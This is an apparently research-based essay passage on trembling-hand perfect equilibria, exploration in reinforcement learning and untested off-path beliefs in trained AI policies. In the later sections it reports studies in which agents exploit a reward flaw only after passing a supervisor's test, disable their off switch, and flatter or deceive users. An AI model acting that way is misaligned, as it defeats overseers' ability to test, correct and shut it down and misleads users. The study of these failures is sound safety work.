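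For example, suppose a small model learns to predict which of the three states will occur, from data in which state 1 always occurs. The usual training loss is $-\log p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability the model gives state 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, versions A and B both have a loss of about 0.0102. The loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between states 2 and 3.

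What happens to that division depends on how the model stores its beliefs. If it has one adjustable number $z_i$ for each state and converts these to probabilities $p_i$ with softmax, gradient descent in small steps gives

$$\frac{dz_2}{dt}=-p_2,\qquad \frac{dz_3}{dt}=-p_3.$$

The number for the more probable of the two states falls faster, so the conditional belief moves towards 50% in both versions, but very slowly. In version A, the conditional probability of state 2 takes about 800,000 steps of size 1 to fall from 99% to 67%, and by then the training loss is below one millionth.

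Suppose instead that the model has one number for the probability that state 1 is false, and another for how that probability divides between states 2 and 3. The second number doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent never changes it, and version A stays at 99% and version B at 1%. The data and the loss are the same in both designs, and neither the drift to 50% in the first nor the lack of change in the second is a response to evidence about 2026.

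Shared parameters and pretraining can give a large language model sensible conditional beliefs and sensible replies, but the 2025 prompts in the last stage of training do not guarantee either.

An observer would also struggle to infer such a belief from the model's replies. Suppose the assistant answers a 2026 prompt by asking the user to confirm the date. It might be almost certain that the prompt is a test, or it might consider both explanations equally likely and want to avoid a mistake. It might also have learned to ask for confirmation whenever a prompt looks unusual, without any belief about why the date is there.

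## What do trembling-hand equilibria say about situations that never arise?

Game theorists need a theory of how players would respond to moves that nobody expects. Their best-known approach assumes that every player occasionally makes a mistake, so every situation has some chance of arising.

A strategy in game theory is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If $u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when $i$ uses strategy $s_i$ and the others use $s_{-i}$, the condition is

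$$u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\ge u_i(s_i',s_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i'.$$

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already controls. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it or start a price war. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) also introduces this problem with an entry deterrence game. The table gives the entrant's payoff, then the incumbent's.

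| | Incumbent would accommodate | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant enters | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. A price war would hurt the incumbent too, but if the entrant enters with probability $p$, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by only $2p$. When $p=0$, the plan doesn't lower the payoff at all, so the equilibrium condition permits it. For the same reason, the training objective permits bad replies to 2026 prompts.

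Although the incumbent never carries out its plan to fight, the plan keeps the entrant out and raises the incumbent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the incumbent would fight with probability $q$, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is $1-2q$, so any $q$ of at least one half is enough to deter entry.

Reinhard Selten's first remedy, from 1965, was subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that begins at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far. Once the entrant has entered, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, equates this requirement with Bellman's principle of optimality in reinforcement learning, under which the remaining decisions must be optimal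 from whatever state the agent is in.

Subgame perfection adds no constraint where a player must move without knowing exactly what has happened, because no subgame begins there. Selten (1974) returned to this problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, conceding that the earlier use of "perfect" was premature and offering a new definition.

### Perturbed games

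In the new definition, each player has a small probability of "momentary insanity" at every decision point, as van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes it. If the player intends to take action $c$ at point $h$ with probability $s_h(c)$, the actual probability is

$$\tilde s_h(c)=(1-\varepsilon_h)\,s_h(c)+\varepsilon_h\,\sigma_h(c).$$

Here $\varepsilon_h$ is the probability of a mistake and $\sigma_h(c)$ is the probability that a mistake results in action $c$. All these probabilities are positive, so every action has some chance of occurring. A mistake at one point does not change the chance of a mistake at another.

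A perturbed game is the original game with a particular set of mistake probabilities. Each player chooses the best strategy to intend, given that everyone may make mistakes. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium, or trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the mistake probabilities go to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did.

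In the entry game, suppose the entrant enters by mistake one time in 1,000. Planning to fight then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 0.002. If the mistake happens one time in a billion, the reduction is much smaller but still positive, so the incumbent plans to accommodate in every perturbed game. The entrant therefore does better by entering, and the equilibrium based on the threat disappears.

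Trembles can also decide between equilibria when no decision point is off-path. Suppose two players choose at the same time and always receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses c | Player 2 chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses b | 1 | 1 |

The pairs (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) all give each player 1, the highest possible payoff, so all three are Nash equilibria. If player 2 chooses d with probability $\delta>0$, a gives player 1 an expected payoff of $1-\delta$, while b still gives 1. If player 1 chooses a with probability $\gamma>0$, c gives player 2 a payoff of 1, while d gives an expected payoff of $1-\gamma$. In every perturbed game, player 1 therefore intends b and player 2 intends c, so only (b, c) is perfect.

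Two policies trained together could settle on (a, c) and earn the maximum reward. The weakness of a would appear only if player 2 made a mistake, or if a developer replaced player 2 with a policy that sometimes chooses d.

Both a and d are weakly dominated, meaning that another action is never worse and sometimes better. Van Damme reports that when players choose their whole strategies at once, no perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy. With two players, any equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is also perfect.

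### Which mistakes are likely?

The definition requires only that some sequence of vanishing mistakes supports the equilibrium. In the entry game, every sequence leads to the same result because the entrant can enter in only one way. Van Damme analyses a game in which the choice of sequence matters. The version below adds a story and sets one payoff, which the original leaves open, to 2. An entrant can stay out, enter with a good product or enter with a bad one. The incumbent sees the entry but not the product's quality.

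| | Incumbent holds its price | Incumbent cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter with good product | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Enter with bad product | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

If the incumbent plans to cut its price, the entrant does best to stay out. If the entrant enters anyway, whether the incumbent should cut its price depends on the product. Suppose the entrant mistakenly launches the good product with probability $g$ and the bad one with probability $m$. Across these mistakes, the incumbent's expected payoff is $g+m$ from holding its price and $2m$ from cutting it, so cutting is better whenever $m>g$. This holds if the probabilities are one in a million for the good product and two in a million for the bad one, so staying out is part of a perfect equilibrium.

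Now suppose the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses a product. The good product is better for the entrant whatever the incumbent does, so after entering by mistake, the entrant would launch the bad product only through a second mistake. If each mistake has probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a bad entry is about $\varepsilon^2$ and that of a good one is about $\varepsilon$. The incumbent should then hold its price, so the entrant should enter. Both versions have the same plans and payoffs, but the answer depends on whether a mistake affects one move or the entire plan.

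Later definitions of equilibrium differ mainly in what they assume about mistakes. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, attach a belief about what has happened so far to every decision point, including off-path ones. In a sequential equilibrium, each decision must be optimal for the rest of the game given those beliefs. The beliefs must be a limit of beliefs calculated from strategies that give every action positive probability, much like the conditional beliefs in Myerson's definition. Mistakes determine what players believe after an unexpected move, but players need not guard against further mistakes.

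All three equilibria of the common-payoff game are therefore sequential, since choosing a is optimal for a player who is certain of c. The price threat is also a sequential equilibrium when the entrant makes a single choice, if the incumbent would believe after an entry that the product was probably bad. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and van Damme reports that the perfect and sequential equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs. They differ only when some payoffs are exactly tied, as in the common-payoff game.

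*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) defines proper equilibrium, a stricter form of perfect equilibrium which assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. If action $a$ has a lower payoff than action $b$, the probability of $a$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of $b$, where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. When the incumbent plans to cut its price, entering with the good product gives the entrant a payoff of 1 and entering with the bad one gives 0. Entering with the bad product must then be the much rarer mistake, so the incumbent should hold its price, which rules out the threat to cut it.

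*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that this theory does not justify its central assumption that severe mistakes are much rarer than milder ones. Learning could justify it, since a larger loss of reward produces a larger correction, but only for mistakes that occur in training.

Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium assumes that players guard against other people's mistakes but not their own future ones. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, show why guarding against one's own future mistakes and ignoring them can both lead to odd results. In one of their games, player 1 can make a decision or hand it to player 2. Whoever decides can give both players 1 or give both 0. If player 1 expects to slip 2% of the time and player 2 to slip 1% of the time, handing over the decision gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for keeping it. Perfect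 equilibrium therefore allows player 1 to hand over a decision that player 1 could simply get right, but quasi-perfect equilibrium does not.

In another of Blume and Meier's games, a single player can take 1 immediately or continue to a choice between 1 and 0. Perfect equilibrium requires taking the 1 immediately, because the player might later choose 0 by mistake. Quasi-perfect equilibrium leaves out that risk, so it also allows the player to continue. Blume and Meier's definition treats a player's own mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's, and it gives the sensible answer in both games. They also present a game in which no set of strategies is both perfect and quasi-perfect, although such conflicts don't occur for almost all payoffs.

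### Accidents, habits and plans

Some equilibria survive any choice of trembles. In the game with two products, one example is entering with the good product while the incumbent holds its price, because each player would be strictly worse off by changing strategy. *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria* (Kim, 2014) compares two definitions of this kind of robustness, strictly perfect and truly perfect equilibrium, and shows that every truly perfect equilibrium is also strictly perfect.

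Some games have no equilibrium that is robust to all trembles. Suppose a developer can send the assistant an ordinary 2025 prompt, a genuine 2026 prompt or a test with a false date, and gets payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, whatever the assistant replies. The developer always sends the ordinary prompt. As with versions A and B of the assistant, the best reply to a 2026 tag depends on whether the developer is more likely to send a genuine 2026 prompt or a test by mistake, so no reply is right for all trembles. Proper equilibrium selects using the date, because sending a test is the worse mistake for the developer. If the payoffs of 1 and 0 were swapped, it would select rejecting the date. The assistant's correct reply would then depend on how the developer ranks two actions it never takes.

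Selten's assumption that mistakes are independent creates a different problem. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game owns a chain of stores and faces a new entrant in each of 20 towns, one after another. It has no reason to fight in the last town. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town cannot deter the last entrant, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Subgame perfection therefore requires the incumbent to accommodate every time. Most people would expect it to fight early to scare off later entrants, and Selten called this conflict the chain store paradox.

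Under independent trembles, an entrant who has watched the incumbent fight ten times must conclude that it slipped ten times and will probably accommodate next. A small doubt about the incumbent changes this conclusion. Suppose an ordinary incumbent fights only by mistake, one time in 1,000, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the incumbent is a kind that always fights. After $n$ fights in a row, the probability that it always fights is about

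$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6}+10^{-3n}},$$

which is 50% after two fights and 99.9% after three. An ordinary incumbent might then fight deliberately in order to look like one that always does. Van Damme describes models of this kind by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a tiny probability that the incumbent prefers to fight makes fighting rational while many towns remain.

Van Damme uses the term "persistent rationality" for the underlying assumption that players expect one another to act rationally even after seeing many irrational moves. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, proposes a weaker requirement, because it is hard to justify expecting rational play in a situation that only irrational play can produce. The economist Robert Aumann, however, defends the assumption for games in which everyone sees every move, and proves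 that common knowledge of rationality in such games implies the backward reasoning of the chain store game.

A surprising move may also be deliberate. In a game that van Damme discusses, player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or give it up and play a coordination game with player 2. If both choose player 1's preferred venue, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose the other venue, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because player 2 would insist on the venue that gives player 1 only 1. This equilibrium is perfect, and even proper. But a rational player 1 would give up 2 only in the hope of getting 3. If player 2 concludes this, they should choose player 1's preferred venue, which makes giving up the 2 worthwhile. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. Under the trembling-hand account, player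 2 can instead treat the surprise as an accident with no bearing on what player 1 will do next.

### Strategies computed by game-solving programs

Researchers can measure behaviour at unreached decision points in card and dice games, because a program can store the entire game. They usually judge a strategy for a two-player zero-sum game by its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can win with the best reply to it than they would win in equilibrium. A strategy with zero exploitability can still respond poorly to an opponent's mistake. Suppose a game is worth zero to both players, and the opponent makes a mistake that should lose them 10 chips. A reply that wins none of those chips can still be part of an equilibrium, because the opponent has gained nothing from the mistake.

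*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains why common solvers learn little at points in a game that are rarely reached. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the basis of many poker programs, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. Each addition to a total is weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that point. As the opponent learns to avoid a point, the additions shrink towards zero and can no longer correct totals from early in training. Policy gradients have a similar weakness, but their updates are also weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the point.

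If every action must have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, every point in the game can be reached, but some remain extremely unlikely. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a point that takes four of the opponent's mistakes to reach can have a probability of $10^{-12}$, so a blunder there that loses a whole chip lowers the player's expected winnings by only $10^{-12}$ chips. A larger $\varepsilon$ speeds up learning at these points but makes the players adapt to mistakes that a competent opponent would rarely make.

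Ren and colleagues therefore start with frequent mistakes and make them rarer as the strategy improves:

1. Give every action a minimum probability, which was 0.1 at the start in six of their seven test games.
2. Update the strategy by regret minimisation, usually with a small pull towards a recent version of itself. The pull is meant to make the latest strategy converge, and not only the average over training.
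3. At each decision point, divide the regret by the probability that the opponent's play leads there. This gives the size of the mistake as if the opponent had certainly played to that point.
4. When the largest of these regrets falls below a threshold, reduce both the minimum probability and the threshold, and continue.

The test games were versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, with between 12 and 34,952 decision points. Existing methods with a fixed minimum probability did poorly at reducing the largest regret in every game except Kuhn poker, the simplest. When Ren and colleagues fixed the minimum probability at 0.1 in their own method, regret fell quickly but exploitability stayed high. At 0.001, progress was slower, and in the smaller version of Goofspiel the largest regret did not fall.

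The adaptive version did better on both measures across the games and always ended with a minimum probability of 0.001 or less. In Liar's Dice, it reduced the largest regret to below $10^{-10}$, with about the same exploitability as methods without trembles. Ren and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each game, and they measured regret, rather than winnings against opponents who make mistakes.

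### When an unreached situation becomes common

A solver may also treat a situation as off-path when it will be common in actual play. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) study programs that prepare a rough strategy for a whole game, called a blueprint, and improve it during play by solving the part of the game they have reached. To avoid guessing the opponent's earlier moves, the program solves an artificial "gadget game", in which the opponent can choose which hidden situations to enter. Any equilibrium of the gadget game is safe, meaning it leaves the program no more exploitable than the blueprint did.

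Equilibria that are equally good in the gadget game can differ greatly in the full game. In one example, chance picks one of three situations, and the players then play a coin-matching game. One situation gives player 1 a bonus for most outcomes, so the opponent never enters it in the gadget game, and player 1 can play anything there. In the full game, chance picks that situation a third of the time. One gadget solution guarantees player 1 an average of 7/9 in the full game, which is the best possible. Another always plays tails in the bonus situation and guarantees only 1/3, so its exploitability is 4/9.

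Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent tremble, but only at the artificial decisions that the gadget adds. The program must then play sensibly in every situation the opponent might enter. They tested this in Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, using 25 partly trained blueprints and 20 random ones for each game. The trembles did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some tests by more than half. The solver needed more steps to converge fully, but stopping early gave results no worse than solving without trembles.

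The choice of trembles affected the results here too. Kubíček and colleagues compared no trembles, equally likely trembles, and trembles proportional to how often the blueprint's opponent would reach each situation. They recommend the last. With one type of gadget, it performed about as well as assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint, but kept the safety guarantee.

Trembles cannot help when the safety condition rules out the good strategies. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the blueprint always plays rock, any change would do worse against scissors. The program's only equilibrium strategy in the gadget game is therefore to keep playing rock, even though an opponent who plays paper always beats it.

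### What a trained policy lacks

Selten's definition starts from a complete description of the game, including every decision point, action and payoff. Ren and colleagues' program has such a description and can check its regret at all 34,952 decision points. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and most have no recorded reward. Garrido-Merchán warns that a method valid for planning, where the agent has the model of its world, may be unusable for learning, where it has only samples.

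The definition also perturbs only the players' actions, not chance events. A theorist can make trembles produce a 2026 tag by treating the sender as a player, as in the game between the developer and the assistant, but must then decide how likely each of the sender's mistakes is. Kubíček and colleagues knew exactly where the gadget game differed from the full game, so they could put the trembles in the right place. A developer seldom knows exactly where training differs from use.

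Perfect equilibrium also assumes that a player who has made a mistake will choose optimally at the next decision. Selten formalises this by assigning each decision point to a separate agent with the same payoffs. But a network's decisions share parameters, so whatever caused one mistake may also cause the next, as with the agent whose circuits were damaged. Once further training makes mistakes rare, a network may also lose what it learned while they were common, just as some of the networks trained on a full group later lost part of its rule.

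Suppose the file-managing assistant deletes a user's files without asking. If restoring them from a backup is the best action available, the assistant's strategy in a perfect equilibrium must be to restore them. A trained assistant that never deleted files in training has had no practice restoring them, and the fault that led it to delete the files may also lead it to delete the backup.

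## Does exploration during training do the work of trembles?

Many learning algorithms act at random some of the time, much like the trembles that game theorists add to a game for analysis. Under ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, an agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. Developers often reduce ε as training goes on. Garrido-Merchán compares this schedule to Selten's sequence of vanishing mistakes and concludes that an ε-greedy learner "implicitly targets" trembling-hand perfection. If so, ordinary exploration would teach a policy to behave sensibly in situations it no longer reaches after training.

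The claim holds in the common-payoff game, where action a is worse than b only when player 2 chooses d. With ε = 0.01, a player 2 who prefers c still tries d about once in 200 rounds, so a player 1 who keeps learning will eventually prefer b.

Garrido-Merchán also matches Boltzmann exploration to proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are much rarer than milder ones. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. In the game with two products, if the incumbent plans to cut its price, the entrant gets 2 for staying out, 1 for entering with the good product and 0 for entering with the bad one. An ε-greedy entrant makes both mistakes equally often, which leaves the incumbent indifferent between cutting its price and holding it. With Boltzmann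 exploration at $\tau=0.1$, the entrant is about 22,000 times as likely to enter with the good product as with the bad one, so the incumbent should hold its price. But the entrant enters only about once in 22,000 games, so the incumbent has few chances to learn this.

### Learners that allow for their own mistakes

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently to the same random actions. Both estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they make the update

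$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma V'-Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V'$ is an estimate of what $s'$ is worth. Q-learning sets $V'=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. Sarsa sets $V'=Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, even if it chose that action at random.

Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long route worth 8. At one point on the short route, one of its four actions sends it down a staircase, which makes the trip's total −100, and the other three are harmless. With ε = 0.1, the robot picks the bad action at random with probability 0.025. The short route is then worth $0.975\times10-0.025\times100=7.25$ on average, so Sarsa learns to take the long one. Q-learning values the short route at 10 and takes it, although the robot falls on one trip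 in 40. If ε drops below about 0.073, Sarsa switches to the short route.

Sarsa's value estimates account for the agent's own future mistakes, as perfect equilibrium requires. Q-learning's estimates account only for other players' mistakes, which affect the observed rewards, so Q-learning is closer to quasi-perfect equilibrium. The two algorithms can therefore target different equilibria even when both use ε-greedy exploration.

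The amount of noise can also matter, although Selten's definition covers only the limit as the noise goes to zero. *Decoding trust* (2023) simulated Q-learners in a trust game and treated their exploration rate as a tremble once their behaviour had settled. Trust was lower at higher exploration rates.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study cases where the action that takes effect can differ from the one the policy selects. Examples include Selten's trembles, a damaged motor, and a supervisor who overrides the agent. They add to the environment a probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This probability can depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

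Q-learning with a lookup table provably converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The same is true of "virtual Sarsa", which updates its estimates using a next action drawn from the agent's intended policy. "Empirical Sarsa" instead uses the next action that actually took effect, so it accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. It converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that earn more reward, account for modifications at every step.

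In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment reversed its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3. The table shows what each algorithm learned, with average rewards calculated from these payoffs. The last two columns come from separate tests. In one, an agent could disable its off switch, and in the other, it could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made its later actions erratic.

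| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in the supervisor's test and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

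The algorithms that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch, both times because they took into account what would happen to their later actions. An agent that allows for its own trembles is therefore not always safer. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruption as a modified action.

Langlois and Everitt also point out that an ε-greedy policy may not explore fully when something else changes its actions. For example, if a filter blocks every attempt by the file-managing assistant to delete files without asking, the assistant cannot learn through random actions what to do after such a deletion.

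### How far random actions reach

Even without a filter, random actions seldom lead far from the current policy. Suppose an agent has four actions and ε = 0.1, and it can reach some state only by taking five particular actions in a row, none of which it currently prefers. It takes each with probability $0.1/4=0.025$, so it reaches the state with probability

$$0.025^5\approx 9.8\times10^{-9},$$

or about once in 100 million episodes. If the agent already preferred four of the five actions, it would get there about once in 55 episodes. Exploration is therefore much better at testing small departures from a policy than at testing different plans.

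Reducing ε makes distant states even harder to reach. If ε is $1/t$ in episode $t$, a state that needs one particular random action gets about 3.6 expected visits in a million episodes, and the visits continue indefinitely. A state that needs two gets only

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{4t}\right)^2\approx0.10$$

expected visits however long training lasts, and there is a 90% chance that the agent never visits it. The schedule makes trembles vanish, as in Selten's definition, but the agent has no time to learn what to do after two of them. Selten's players, by contrast, choose their best strategies for each level of noise before the noise is reduced.

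Algorithms built to find perfect equilibria imitate trembles more closely. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) solves a series of games with smaller and smaller trembles, in phases that grow longer.

Language models usually explore by sampling replies from their own probabilities instead of choosing tokens uniformly at random. This favours plausible replies, but a particular sequence of five tokens that each have a 1% chance comes up, on average, only once in 10 billion samples.

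Exploration changes only the policy's actions, so it cannot produce inputs that no sequence of actions leads to. For example, if the year tag comes from a clock that reads 2025 throughout training, the assistant will not see a 2026 tag unless it can change the clock.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

An agent that doesn't explore can be wrong about an action forever. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent would accommodate an entrant, but the entrant expects a price war. The entrant stays out and so observes nothing that contradicts this belief. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything the player observes but may be false about what would happen off-path. The equilibrium in this example is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would gain 1 by entering.

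A little exploration is enough to correct this mistake. Suppose the entrant is a Q-learner that values entering at −1 and staying out at 0. Each time it enters, it receives 1, and with a step size of 0.1 its estimate of the value of entering after $n$ entries is $1-2(0.9)^n$. The estimate becomes positive at the seventh entry. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the entrant enters about once in 20 games, so it changes its policy after about 140 games.

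An agent that understood what it could learn would not explore at a fixed rate. In *Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017), Fudenberg and He treat trembles as deliberate experiments by players who are unsure how others behave. Their definition limits how often one player trembles onto a strategy relative to another player. They show that rational learning leads to these limits, as do some simpler, nearly optimal rules. The definition selects intuitive equilibria in several games where perfect and proper equilibrium rule nothing out. An ε-greedy learner may not follow these limits, since it experiments just as often when it has nothing to learn.

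Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a related idea to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. In their model of flattery, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake. Users approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, can only represent worlds in which these probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, so it assumes that whatever makes agreement more popular makes honesty less so. If it agrees in a fraction $\pi_S$ of its replies, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its data is

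$$\theta^*=\pi_S\,p_S+(1-\pi_S)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers agreement whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees concludes that $\theta=0.6$, expects honesty to win approval only 40% of the time, and continues to agree. Exploration corrects this only if the agent is honest in more than 20% of its replies, because honesty in a fraction $h$ of replies gives $\theta^*=0.6-0.5h$, and the agent prefers agreement while $\theta^*>0.5$. An ε-greedy agent with two actions would therefore need ε above 0.4, and an agent whose trembles shrink to zero would keep agreeing forever.

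The trap arises because a single parameter determines the estimated values of both actions. A lookup table with a separate estimate for each action would eventually learn the values 0.6 and 0.9 at any constant exploration rate. Shared parameters can therefore prevent evidence about a rarely tried action from correcting its estimated value. But this doesn't show that language models make the mistake that Xu, Qu and colleagues assume, because a large network could easily represent approval of agreement and approval of honesty separately.

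In one case in their model of deception, the agent fails because its set of possible beliefs is too limited, not because it explores too little. Honesty earns a reward of 10, successful deception earns 100 and being caught earns −100, so deception has the higher expected reward if the chance of being caught is below 45%. An agent that cannot believe this chance is above 10% will deceive even if it has plenty of evidence that it is caught every time.

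False beliefs can also support good behaviour. Suppose an agent is honest because it thinks it would be caught deceiving 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If it never tries deception, it won't discover that deceiving earns 40 on average. Exploration would correct the belief and lead the agent to deceive.

Xu, Qu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models without changing the models' weights. The models made 50 choices in a row and could see their ten most recent results. In the flattery experiment, the models reliably chose honesty only when honesty's approval rate was above one half and agreement's was below one half. When both rates were high, models often stayed with the action they had settled on, and when both were low, they kept switching. These results fit the theory, but a model that simply repeated an action after approval and switched after disapproval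 would behave similarly without any false belief about users.

In the deception experiment, system prompts set the models' beliefs about their chance of being caught. Models with overconfident prompts deceived nearly every time, even when the risk was close to 100%, while models with pessimistic prompts almost never did, even at zero risk. This is evidence that prompts can outweigh ten recent results, but only weak evidence that rewards cannot correct such behaviour in training, because the experiment involved no training.

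### Resistance to threats that no longer come

A policy can also lose a good response when that response eliminates the situations that call for it. Suppose an assistant learns to refuse threats, and people stop threatening it as a result. How it would respond to a threat then no longer affects its reward, so training no longer maintains the refusal.

For example, suppose the assistant refuses with probability $\sigma(z)$, and training has raised $z$ to 3, so it refuses 95% of the time. If the only remaining influence on $z$ is the weight penalty from the parcel example, $z$ halves about every 6,900 steps. The refusal rate falls to 82% after one halving and 68% after two, while the assistant's average reward stays the same. If people notice and begin to threaten it again, further training can restore the refusals, but only if training hasn't ended by then.

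Economists call such changes drift. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, observe that models of learning in games often have connected sets of resting points instead of isolated ones. The equilibria in such a set involve the same behaviour on the path of play and differ only off it. Learning does not move players from one point in the set to another, so small disturbances can determine where they end up and whether they stay in the set.

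In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In a simplified version with a sum of 4, the proposer either offers an even split, which the responder always accepts, or demands 3. If the responder refuses such demands with probability $q$, demanding 3 earns the proposer $3(1-q)$ on average, which is less than the even split when $q$ is above one third. Refusing costs the responder 1, so perfect equilibrium requires the responder to accept. But once the proposer stops demanding 3, being willing to refuse costs the responder nothing.

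Now suppose that proposers demand 3 by mistake with a small probability ε, and that the responder's own noise pulls $q$ towards one half at rate δ. A standard model of learning then gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-\varepsilon\,q(1-q)+\delta\left(\tfrac12-q\right).$$

The first term is what the responder learns from the occasional demand, and the second is drift. If responders start with a high refusal rate and δ is twice ε, $q$ settles at about 38%, which is enough to keep proposers making fair offers. If δ equals ε, $q$ falls below one third and proposers go back to making demands. Only the ratio of δ to ε matters, so making both kinds of noise a thousand times smaller does not change the outcome. In the first case, the players do not approach a perfect equilibrium even though noise never stops and every situation keeps occurring.

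Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue that the payoffs in the real Ultimatum Game are likely to make responders noisier than proposers. They find that when responders are noisier, learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions that small versions of the game are more useful when explicitly related to the full game, so the figures of 38% and one third apply only to the simplified version.

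Selten perturbs the game and assumes that players respond optimally to the perturbed version, whereas Binmore and Samuelson perturb the learning process, so noise can change players' intentions as well as their actions. Training a neural network is more like the second case, because random batches, weight penalties and training on other tasks can all change how the network responds to threats, even if no threats occur during training.

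### When the reward depends on the policy

Exploration shows what happens when an agent departs briefly from its policy, but not what would happen if the agent had a different policy and others knew about it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks good. But if other drivers know that all self-driving cars are careful, they may cut the cars off, which makes careful driving less attractive.

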